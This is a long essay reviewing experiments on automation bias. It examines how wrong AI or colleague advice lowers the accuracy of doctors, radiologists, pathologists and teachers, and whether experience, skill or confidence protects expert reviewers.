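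Finally, a reviewer can examine the machine's reasons and find them convincing. Older systems gave a number or a mark on an image, while language models write an argument. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls the danger of plausible-sounding errors a "fluency trap". In a trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave physicians the case of a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which nerve signals fail to reach the muscles properly. The AI system instead diagnosed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a different and usually fatal disease, and cited a result from an electrical muscle test that appeared nowhere in the case. The researchers had planted the error. A physician could read that answer closely and still be misled, particularly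 if she assumed she had overlooked the test.

### Telling overreliance from a bias toward machines

A drop in accuracy after wrong advice from a machine is evidence of overreliance, but it doesn't show that reviewers defer to machines in particular. Wrong advice from a colleague could have the same effect, since a colleague's estimate can also anchor a reviewer, and colleagues sometimes give bad reasons fluently. To test whether the source matters, researchers need to give reviewers the same wrong advice, labeled as a machine's for some and a person's for others.

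Let $A_{\text{alone}}$ be reviewers' accuracy without advice, and let $A_{\text{machine}}$ and $A_{\text{person}}$ be their accuracy after the same wrong advice from a machine and from a person. The damage done by the machine's advice then splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{alone}} - A_{\text{machine}} = (A_{\text{alone}} - A_{\text{person}}) + (A_{\text{person}} - A_{\text{machine}})$$

The first bracket is the harm the advice would do if it came from a colleague, and the second is the extra harm it does because it comes from a machine. If reviewers get 80% of cases right alone, 67% after a colleague's wrong advice and 65% after a machine's, the machine's advice lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points, of which only 2 are specific to the machine. The second bracket is negative when reviewers resist a machine's errors better than a colleague's.

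If much of the effect of wrong advice is specific to machines, teaching reviewers about the machine's weaknesses may help. If almost none of it is, a hospital that replaces the software with a human second reader will gain nothing on the cases that the second reader gets wrong, and it might do better to change how its doctors receive second opinions of any kind.

### Experiments without a human comparison

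Most experiments on doctors have no human advisor for comparison, so they can measure the total accuracy lost to wrong advice but not how much of the loss is specific to AI. In a 2023 study that Bihorac summarizes, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to judge cases of acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below its unaided level. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used could have alerted them to its faults, but it recovered little of the loss. The share of clinicians who abandoned a right answer may be higher than the net drop of 11.3 points suggests, because any clinician the advice happened to correct would offset one it misled.

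*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, recorded general practitioners' judgments of skin lesions before and after they saw information that supposedly came from an AI system. When the information was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 points and correct decisions about what to do next fell by 29, yet the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points. The rise in confidence is worrying because a doctor who feels unsure may ask someone else to look.

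Correct advice raised the same doctors' accuracy on everyday cases from 73.6% to 86.8%. That 13.2-point gain and the 24-point loss on the other cases would cancel out if the advice were wrong about 35% of the time. This is a rough calculation, since the wrong advice came with different cases, but it shows why a large loss in an experiment with planted errors doesn't mean that a machine does harm overall. These experiments measure the effect of wrong advice but not how often a machine would give it, because the researchers choose the error rate.

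The trial in Pakistan tested whether training helps physicians resist wrong advice from AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in the summer of 2025, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o, now an old model. Half the physicians were offered error-free suggestions, while the other half were offered suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Bihorac reports that the physicians offered flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those offered error-free ones. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted the model, so the lower average includes some physicians who never saw the flawed advice.

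The gap of 11.6 points may overstate the harm from wrong advice, because the comparison group received advice that was always right and may have benefited from it. If physicians working alone would have averaged 80%, for example, correct advice would have added about 5 points and flawed advice would have taken away about 7. A trial by Goh and colleagues gives some idea of how large the benefit might be. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 50 physicians in that trial worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4, and that access to the model raised their median score by only 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). If correct advice helped the physicians in Pakistan equally little, most of the gap was harm from wrong advice. However, the two trials used different physicians and different cases, and GPT-4's advice in Goh's trial was not guaranteed to be right.

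All the physicians in the Pakistan trial took the course, so the trial doesn't show how much it helped them, only that it didn't fully protect them from automation bias.

### Physicians who saw the results of their own decisions

The doctors in those studies never learned whether their answers were right. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians the information they needed to catch the machine's error themselves. They used an online survey platform to recruit working doctors and kept 223 for analysis, 105 in the first experiment and 118 in the second. The physicians averaged more than ten years of experience.

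Each physician treated 60 fictional patients who had an invented disease. An AI system had classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the classification was worthless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients as the correct rating.

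| | Classified as highly sensitive | Classified as low sensitivity | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians followed the classification when they chose whom to treat, and after 60 patients they still believed it. In the first experiment, their choices made the classification look correct. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover but only about 14 of the others, because fewer of the others received a drug that worked. The physicians also left only about 3 of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little evidence of how those patients would do without the drug. They left about 13 of the others untreated, and their average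 rating for that group, 51, was almost exactly right.

In the second experiment, the physicians had enough data to judge the treatment's effect on the "low sensitivity" patients. The average physician left about 19 of them untreated and could have seen that they recovered as often as the treated ones. Yet the average rating for that group was 47, when the correct answer was 0. Even without an AI system, people often believe that a treatment works when they see many patients take it and recover, and they overlook those who recover without it. The AI's classification seems to have added about 20 points to the rating for the patients it classified as more sensitive, on top of an overestimate that the physicians made for both groups.

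The physicians' stated opinions of AI did little to explain their behavior. In the first experiment, they rated the classification's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average. The difference in how they treated the two groups was not significantly larger among physicians who rated reliability higher or among those with a more positive general attitude toward AI.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that some deference was reasonable. Clinicians normally work with validated protocols, and the instructions gave the physicians no reason to doubt this one. Because the disease and the drug were both unknown, they also had no knowledge of their own to judge it by. But deference was easier to excuse in the early treatment decisions than in the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

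The experiments also had no group who believed that a person had classified the patients. In an earlier study by the same team, internet volunteers made the same errors with a classification that the researchers didn't attribute to AI. The two studies also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that people may trust a ready-made classification whether or not they think it came from AI.

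### The same wrong advice under two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran the comparison that the medical experiments lack. They recruited 1,339 working teachers in Greece, who had taught for almost 20 years on average. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in the subject they taught, a list stating which of its five answers were correct, and an earlier grader's score of 5 out of 10, and then gave their own grade.

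The earlier score of 5 was always wrong. About half the teachers saw work with four of five answers correct, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The rest saw work with only one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also randomized whether the instructions attributed the score to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system. They then measured the gap between each teacher's grade and the deserved grade, which was 3 points for a teacher who left the 5 unchanged.

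| Score shown | Average gap, colleague's score | Average gap, AI's score | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the score was too harsh, the teachers left a larger error in place if they believed the score came from AI than if they believed it came from a human. The difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the error left under the human label, after adjusting for each teacher's subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics in a regression. Without that adjustment, the averages differed by only about 14%. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

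This is algorithm appreciation among experienced professionals, with advice that was plainly wrong, but the effect is fairly small. The adjusted difference is a tenth of the 3-point error the researchers planted, and more than four-fifths of the gap under the AI label also appeared when the score came from a colleague. Some of that common gap may not be due to the advice, because no teacher graded the work without seeing a score, and a few might have given a 7 to four correct answers out of five anyway.

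Even under the AI label, teachers corrected the harsh score more fully than the lenient one, leaving average gaps of 1.58 and 1.81 respectively, so the results don't mean that they prefer to leave harsh grades alone. These teachers tended to be generous, but believing that a harsh score came from AI made them somewhat less generous in correcting it.

The confidence interval for lenient scores extends to 0.41, so the result is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. However, Goulas and colleagues report that when they analyzed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores. This is better evidence of an asymmetry than finding a significant effect for one and not the other.

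Why would harshness matter? After grading, the teachers rated the earlier grader's ability, fairness, intentions and responsibility, and how well they understood the reasons for the score. Goulas and colleagues think that harshness makes an AI grader seem competent, and that teachers correct a competent grader less. By their estimate, perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect on harsh scores and perceived responsibility for 47%. (These add up to more than 100% because the ratings overlap.)

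The ratings don't fit that explanation well. On average the teachers considered the AI grader less able than the human one, though the difference was smaller when the score was harsh. If the AI label lowered their opinion of the grader, and a low opinion led them to correct more, they should have corrected the AI's harsh score more than the colleague's. Another problem is that the teachers rated the grader after deciding whether to correct the score, so those who had let it stand had a reason to describe the grader as competent. The label was randomly assigned, so the evidence for its effect doesn't depend on this explanation.

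In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou says the most surprising finding was the gap between what teachers said about AI and what they did. The auditors whom Commerford and colleagues tested showed the opposite gap. They sometimes discounted an AI system's evidence even though they rated the system about as credible as their own specialists. A survey of trust in AI would therefore have given the wrong impression of how both groups behaved.

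A randomized study of physicians who teach internal medicine found no comparable effect of the source. According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), the physicians rated AI consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed had made them. The West Point cadets studied by Kahn and colleagues also switched answers about equally often after advice from either source. A strong, general bias toward machines should have appeared in both studies.

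Equal adoption rates can still hide a bias of the kind Goulas and colleagues found. If they had reported only the AI label's average effect across harsh and lenient scores, about 0.1 points, readers could easily have taken it for no effect. Physicians might similarly defer more to a machine that recommends caution and less to one that recommends doing nothing, yet adopt the same share of advice overall. To test this, researchers would have to vary the direction of the error, as the Greek experiment did.

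There is strong evidence that wrong advice misleads experts, but the evidence that it misleads them more when it comes from a machine rests mainly on one kind of error in one experiment. Automation bias in the cockpit sense, where a person stops checking because a machine is running, may still be common in daily work, but a short experiment that shows one case to an attentive volunteer isn't well suited to detecting it.

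In the Greek experiment, the effect of the AI label didn't vary significantly with how long the teachers had taught. It appeared among those under 51 (0.46 points on harsh scores), those with a postgraduate degree (0.44) and those who rated their technological skills highly (0.49), but was close to zero among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these contrasts because some of the confidence intervals overlap. The result for age is especially puzzling because older teachers have usually taught for longer, so if long practice protected them, the effect should also have varied with experience.

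## Experience as skill: do better reviewers catch more wrong advice?

The Greek teachers had a list of the right answers in front of them, so their task required little of the skill that teachers build over a career. The closest tests of whether skill protects a reviewer from wrong advice come from radiology and pathology, where work such as reading a mammogram takes a great deal of skill.

People who expect experience to protect reviewers from wrong advice assume that experience builds skill, that skilled reviewers reach sound judgments of their own, and that those judgments let them notice when the machine's advice is wrong. Any one of these assumptions could be false even if the other two are true.

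To see where the argument breaks, consider only the yes-or-no cases that the machine gets wrong. Let $s$ be the share of them that a reviewer would get right alone, and $k$ the share of those right answers that she keeps after seeing the advice. If she would have been wrong alone, she and the machine agree, and she has little reason to change her mind. Her final accuracy on these cases is therefore roughly

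$$a = s \times k$$

Experience is supposed to raise $s$ by building skill, and $k$ should be high if sound judgment lets a reviewer recognize wrong advice. A reviewer who would get 80% of the cases with wrong advice right alone, but keeps only half of those right answers, ends up at 40%. So does a reviewer who would get 50% right alone and keeps 80% of them. The first reviewer needs a reason to trust her own reading of a case, while the second needs to get better at reading cases.

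### Years served, specialty and measured accuracy

Researchers often measure experience in years because years are easy to record. Training in the specialty and accuracy on test cases are better measures of skill, and a reviewer can score high on one of these three measures and low on another.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. Without the software, three residents with a year or less in neuroradiology found 69% of the aneurysms, three board-certified radiologists found 97%, and three certified neuroradiologists found 94%. The board-certified radiologists were the worst at clearing healthy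 patients, with a specificity of 70%, compared with 81% for the residents and 88% for the neuroradiologists. Across all nine, years in neuroradiology correlated strongly with accuracy, but neither the detection rate nor specificity rose steadily from the least to the most experienced group.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a similar contrast among residents reading breast images. Misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage residents' diagnostic accuracy on malignant cases. Advanced residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging did about as well with misleading output as with correct output, but they were also further along in their training generally, so it's hard to say how much the rotation itself contributed. Early-stage residents also struggled when the AI output was correct, choosing the right category for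 malignant cases only 44% of the time on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast findings.

Professional status is a poor measure of accuracy. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed a British trial in which 30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians each read 180 mammograms twice, with and without software that marked suspicious areas. They scored each reader's skill as the share of women with cancer recalled for further tests minus the share of healthy women recalled. A reader who recalls 80% of the women with cancer and 20% of the healthy women scores 0.6, and one who recalls women at random scores about 0. Without the software, scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

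### Skill on the cases that the machine gets wrong

A reviewer with high overall accuracy may still do badly on the cases where she needs to correct the machine. Povyakalo and colleagues defined a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the software, and compared the 45 cancers that most readers found with the 15 that at least half missed.

| Share of cancers found or correctly marked | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers |
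|---|---|---|
| Six strongest readers, without software | 92% | 40% |
| Other 44 readers, without software | 90% | 29% |
| Software alone | 82% | 27% |

By these figures, the software missed 11 of the harder cancers and 8 of the easier ones, so most of its misses were cancers that people also found hard. A reader with the strongest group's accuracy would find about 79% of all 60 cancers alone, but only about 62% of the 19 that the software missed. For the other readers, the figures are 75% and 55%. These estimates assume that the software's misses were no harder than other cancers in the same column, so they probably overstate how many of the missed cancers readers would find. The strong readers keep some advantage, but every reader's $s$ is lower than her overall accuracy would suggest.

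In a starker example from professional skin diagnosis, accuracy on cases with misleading advice fell from 51.0% before the advice to 43.9% after it, a net loss of about one in seven correct answers. Without any advice, the participants would still have missed nearly half of these cases. These figures come from *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026), which reanalyzed published data from several tasks to compare what people knew before and after wrong advice.

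The second premise also assumes that the reviewer forms a judgment. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when an AI system wrongly suggested there was no cancer. The radiologists also looked directly at the cancers less often and for less time. Some of them may have had no correct judgment to abandon, because they never examined the tissue closely enough to form one. A reader's skill can't prevent these omission errors if she doesn't apply it to the image.

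Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, assembled 60 cases that included 30 cancers, 20 of which the marking software had missed. Twenty professional readers who saw the software's marks recalled 52% of the cancer cases. Nineteen others, with similar years of experience and qualifications, saw the cases without marks and recalled 68%. The gap was widest for cancers on films where the software had placed no marks at all. Readers with the software recalled 21% of these, and readers without it recalled 46%.

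That 25-point gap probably overstates the effect of the unmarked films. The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they only thought of the second group after seeing how badly the first had done. The readers with software also recalled fewer of the cancers that it had marked correctly (81%, compared with 90%), although that difference was not statistically significant. If they were about 9 points less likely to recall women whatever the software marked, about 16 points of the gap would be left to attribute to the missing marks. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched unmarked films less thoroughly, or may have seen something ambiguous and dropped their suspicion because the software hadn't marked it.

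### What "partial protection" means

The best-known comparison of experts and novices is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with help from a fictitious AI system, whose suggestions the researchers chose themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which served to establish the system's credibility, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

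| Radiologists | Number | Average time reading mammograms | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 129.6 months | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The times come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The "moderately experienced" radiologists had read mammograms for barely a year, so it isn't surprising that they did little better than the novices. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, gives the most experienced group's average as more than 15 years, presumably because that figure covers their whole careers.

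On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, very experienced radiologists got between five and six right on average, and inexperienced ones got between two and three. The very experienced radiologists made about a third fewer errors on these cases, but they still got more than half of the cases wrong. There were only five of them, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The reported averages and standard deviations imply a 95% interval of very roughly 13 to 39 percentage points for their advantage. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, but five people could easily be unusual in some way other than their experience.

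It is less clear what the veterans did better. Dratsch and colleagues had nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so they measured $a$ but neither $s$ nor $k$. Suppose that the veterans would have got 80% of the 12 cases right alone and the novices 35%. Then both groups kept about 57% of their right answers, and the veterans were no better at resisting wrong advice. They just had more right answers to start with. If the novices would have got 60% right alone, they kept only a third, and the veterans really were more resistant. (BI-RADS has several categories, so a reader could also go wrong without adopting the suggestion, which muddies both calculations.)

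The similar scores after right suggestions don't settle the question, because a novice who copies a right suggestion scores as well as a veteran who didn't need it. The inexperienced radiologists gave the supposed AI a median accuracy rating of 9 out of 10 and gave themselves a 2, so they had good reason to copy. No one saw the same suggestions labeled as a colleague's, and the novices might have deferred to a senior radiologist just as readily.

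Kim and colleagues provide the missing baseline, because their radiologists read every scan both with and without the software. In half of the scans, the software had flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there. The table gives the share of readings in which the radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at the wrongly flagged spot.

| Radiologists (three in each group) | Without AI | With the false AI finding |
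|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Without AI, the three groups were about equally sure that these spots were harmless. The residents therefore started with about as many confident right answers as the neuroradiologists, but they abandoned most of them when they used AI. This is the best evidence that experience can raise $k$ separately from $s$. However, it comes from three people per group and 30 readings per cell, and it concerns only false alarms. A neuroradiologist who recognizes and dismisses a harmless arterial loop when the software marks it may still overlook an aneurysm that the software leaves unmarked.

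Smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of expert quiz players, those with higher measured skill had better-calibrated trust in an AI teammate, with a calibration gap of 8% compared with 22% for those with lower skill. Even so, these experts sometimes followed the AI when it was wrong and, more often, passed up help they could have used.

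### What it costs to rely less

A reviewer who ignores all advice has a $k$ of 1, so a finding that experienced people rely less on a machine does not by itself show that they use it better.

Rosbach and colleagues' study of 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience, shows the difficulty. The experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates on screen. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumor cells needed for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. Of these changes, 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one (the negative consultations that make up the 7%), and 29 did the reverse. The experts' percentages still became more accurate on average,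 with the typical error falling from about 14 percentage points to 12. Most of that improvement must have come from estimates that moved closer to the truth without crossing the threshold.

The more experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up across four experience bands, so someone with more than 15 years would score about 0.18 below someone with less than five. Only two participants had less than five years, so the estimate for that group is uncertain. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that experience may make pathologists more critical of outside input, but warn that it may also lead them to disregard accurate advice. Either could be true, because they related experience to how far people moved toward the AI's advice and not to how many right answers they kept.

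The result could also arise because long practice makes pathologists more consistent, which would lower their reliance scores even if they all ignored the AI. Two weeks separated the estimates, so some of the change between them had nothing to do with the AI. Suppose two pathologists both ignore an AI estimate of 50%. One answers 30% both times, so her reliance score is 0. The other answers 30% and then, for no particular reason, 36%, so her score is 6/(14 + 6), or 0.3.

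*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* gives more direct evidence that experienced people reject good advice. Doctors looked for signs of cancer in patients with Barrett's esophagus, a condition that raises the risk of it. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis. When their first decision was wrong and the AI's suggestion was right, non-experts were significantly more likely than experts to correct themselves. Experts were also more likely to abandon a correct decision when the AI agreed with it. Stubbornness can't explain that result, which may be noise (p = 0.042).

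The same trade-off appeared among the non-experts who judged art in one of the datasets Liu reanalyzed. Those who did best when the advice was misleading tended to do worse when it was correct. They seem to have differed mainly in how much they relied on the AI, and less in how well they could tell when to rely on it.

Novices can also gain more from the advice. The residents in Kim and colleagues' experiment, who accepted so many false alarms, went from finding 69% of the aneurysms to finding all of them, while the neuroradiologists had little room to improve. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, describes benefit and risk as concentrated in the same junior group. But in its own results, experienced emergency medicine specialists also improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases.

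### Does experience predict who gains overall?

If experienced reviewers lose less from wrong advice and gain less from right advice, their overall benefit could be about the same as anyone else's. Suppose a machine is right in 80% of cases. A novice gains 10 points of accuracy on those cases and loses 40 on the rest, for a net change of zero (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0). An expert gains 2.5 points and loses 10, which is also a net change of zero. The expert loses only a quarter as much accuracy when the advice is wrong, but researchers who looked only at the overall benefit would report that experience makes no difference.

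In the largest study of the question, Yu and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues to find out which of 140 radiologists benefited from the AI's predictions. For the 136 who had answered a survey, they tested three possible predictors: more than six years of experience, a specialty in chest radiology, and earlier use of AI tools. None of these, alone or combined, predicted the benefit across all conditions. On a 100-point scale of error, the radiologists whom the combined model expected to benefit more improved by 0.07 points on average, and those it expected to benefit less improved by 0.09. The actual benefit did vary between radiologists. The half who benefited most improved by 0.47 points, while the other half got worse by 0.36.

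Radiologists who made larger errors when working alone did not gain significantly more or less from the AI than accurate ones. Those who were better without the AI generally remained better with it.

These results count against any simple rule for deciding who should get AI assistance, such as giving it only to junior staff. They are weaker evidence on whether skill protects against wrong advice. When the AI's prediction was close to the truth, as most were, the radiologists' average error fell by about 0.7 points. When a prediction was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by almost 17, but such predictions were too rare to affect the overall average much. Yu and colleagues didn't report whether skilled radiologists resisted those bad predictions better than less skilled ones.

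### Strong readers and regression to the mean

The original British trial found no significant average effect of the software, but Povyakalo and colleagues argued that it helped weaker readers and hurt the strongest ones. With the software, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six strongest readers found 14.5 points fewer of the harder ones (3.4 to 25.7). If they are right, skill did not protect these readers, and the software hurt the most skilled of them most.

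Changes in readers' scores between two tests need cautious interpretation, because each score reflects both skill and luck with that day's cases. Readers with the highest scores are, on average, both skilled and lucky. On a second test their skill remains but their luck doesn't, so their scores tend to fall, while those of the lowest scorers tend to rise. This *regression to the mean* happens whether or not a machine is introduced between the tests.

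To see how large the false effect can be, suppose that a machine changes nothing. A reader's score without it is $x = t + e_1$, and her score with it is $y = t + e_2$, where $t$ is her true skill and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent luck with the same variance. The machine's apparent effect on her is $y - x = e_2 - e_1$. If researchers plot this effect against $x$, the slope is

$$-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e)}{\mathrm{Var}(t) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

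Even if the machine has no effect, the slope is negative whenever luck affects scores. If luck accounts for 40% of the variation, a reader who scores 10 points above average alone will seem to lose 4 points with the machine, and one who scores 10 points below will seem to gain 4. The machine will therefore appear to help weaker readers and hurt stronger ones.

The remedy is to rank readers on one set of cases and measure the AI's effect on another. Yu and colleagues did this, then repeated the analysis using the same cases for both steps. In the repeat analysis, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit significantly more from the AI, by about 0.3 points for each extra point of error they had made alone. With separate cases, the relationship was not significant.

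Povyakalo and colleagues ranked their readers by the same unaided readings that served as the baseline for the software's effect, so luck in those readings could have raised both a reader's rank and baseline. They thought this was unlikely to matter. A reader's skill score depended on avoiding false alarms as well as finding cancers, and they found no significant correlation between the score and the share of cancers found (p = 0.08). If the top six readers earned their rank mainly by raising few false alarms, luck in finding cancers wouldn't have inflated their baseline much.

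That argument has some force, but a p-value of 0.08 with 50 readers is weak evidence that two things are unrelated. Reading alone, the top six found 40% of the harder cancers, compared with 29% for the others and about 31% for all 50 readers. If the six were no better than average on these cancers, they would have dropped from 40% to 31% on a second reading without software, which would account for roughly 10 of the 14.5 points. This is the extreme case, because some of their lead was probably real. But the whole drop amounts to about 13 readings out of 89, and Alberdi and colleagues, who had access to the same data, found that readers changed their decision about a case between the two sessions about 28% of the time.

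Two more details weaken the claim that the software misled the strongest readers. Povyakalo and colleagues drew the line between strong and weak readers after seeing where the effects changed direction, which tends to exaggerate the contrast. And if wrong output had misled the top six, the harm should have been clearest on the cancers that the software failed to mark. They found no significant effect on those cancers alone, though with six readers they could easily have missed one. The weaker readers' small gain is more believable. They were 44 of the 50 readers, so their average can't be far below the overall average, and regression to the mean would explain only about 0.3 of their 1.6-point gain.

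A fair test of whether skill protects reviewers from wrong advice would rank them on one set of cases, then count how many of their right answers they keep after wrong advice on a different set. Yu and colleagues used separate sets of cases, but they measured the benefit of advice that was mostly right. Kim and colleagues measured what happened to right answers, but with only nine people, grouped by career stage rather than by measured skill. Until a study combines the two designs with enough reviewers, the claim that skill itself helps people keep right answers depends heavily on results from three neuroradiologists in Munich.

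## Experience as confidence and habit: why seniority can mislead

Twenty years in a job usually make a reviewer more skilled, but she has probably also come to trust her own judgment more, and her standing rests on skills that her profession valued when she learned them. She may also have used the same software for so long that she no longer thinks about it. Any of this could change how she treats a machine's advice, even if her judgment is no better than a junior colleague's.

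### Trust in the machine and trust in oneself

Rosbach and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which Lee and Moray identified a trade-off between trust in automation and self-confidence. People who trust a system more than their own judgment tend to rely on it. On this account, a reviewer who grows more confident in her own judgment can rely less on a machine even if her trust in it hasn't fallen.

Whether this helps her depends on whether her extra confidence is justified. Suppose she gets 80% of yes-or-no cases right, the machine gets 90% right, and their errors are independent. By the formula for disagreements given earlier, the machine is right in about 69% of the cases where they differ. But if she believes she is right 95% of the time, the same formula gives her 32%, so she keeps her own answer whenever they differ. Her accuracy stays at 80%, when copying the machine would have raised it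 to 90%.

Confidence would protect an experienced reviewer if it were higher in the cases she gets right than in those she gets wrong. A general belief in her own ability doesn't help her tell these cases apart.

Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were more experienced or more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. However, those who felt more confident while working with the AI relied on it more. One possible reason is that people become more confident when they have information from several sources, so a confidence rating taken after they see the AI's advice partly reflects that advice. A survey of reviewers' confidence could therefore link confidence with either more or less reliance, depending on whether reviewers rate their confidence before or after seeing the advice.

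### People who consider themselves experts

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) compared an AI system that always gives advice with one that sometimes withholds it. They analyzed responses from 455 online participants, who each answered eight questions on subjects such as credit cards and retirement planning. Every question had two good options and several poor ones, and the AI recommended only good options. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's recommendation and could then switch, but they never learned whether they had been right.

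One group received AI advice on all eight questions. The other group saw "No advice available" on two questions that the researchers picked at random from the third to the sixth. The researchers had told this group in the instructions that the AI would give advice when its input was judged beneficial. They compared the groups on the last two questions, for which everyone received advice.

The "experts" in this study were the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills highest, whether or not they had credentials. The table shows what share of the last two recommendations participants switched to.

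| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Some refusals did no harm, because when a participant had already chosen one of the good options, the AI recommended the other. The advice mattered most when a self-rated expert had first chosen a poor option. In the group that always got advice, these participants accepted 57% of recommendations early on but only 41% later, so they ended up rejecting most of the advice that would have corrected them. In the other group, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. The later difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013), but the fall within the first group might be (p = 0.08), and the analysis covers only 182 answers.

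Participants' belief in their own expertise seems to have mattered more than their skill. Wolczynski and colleagues replaced the self-ratings with two measures of how often participants' first answers were good, and neither predicted who would respond to the withheld advice. When the AI always gave advice, self-rated experts also accepted less of it than other participants did, even after the researchers adjusted for whether the first answer was good and how sure the participant was of it. They seem to have been generally reluctant to accept the AI's advice, whatever the question.

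Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people find it tiring to keep weighing a machine's opinion against their own. Self-rated experts put the mental effort at 2.6 out of 5 when the AI always advised and 2.1 when it sometimes didn't, while everyone else put it at 2.8 either way. But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 of the 15 percentage points by which the experts' acceptance rose. Participants rated the effort after they had finished, so those who had resisted the advice may have remembered it as more of a burden.

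### When responsibility grows with experience

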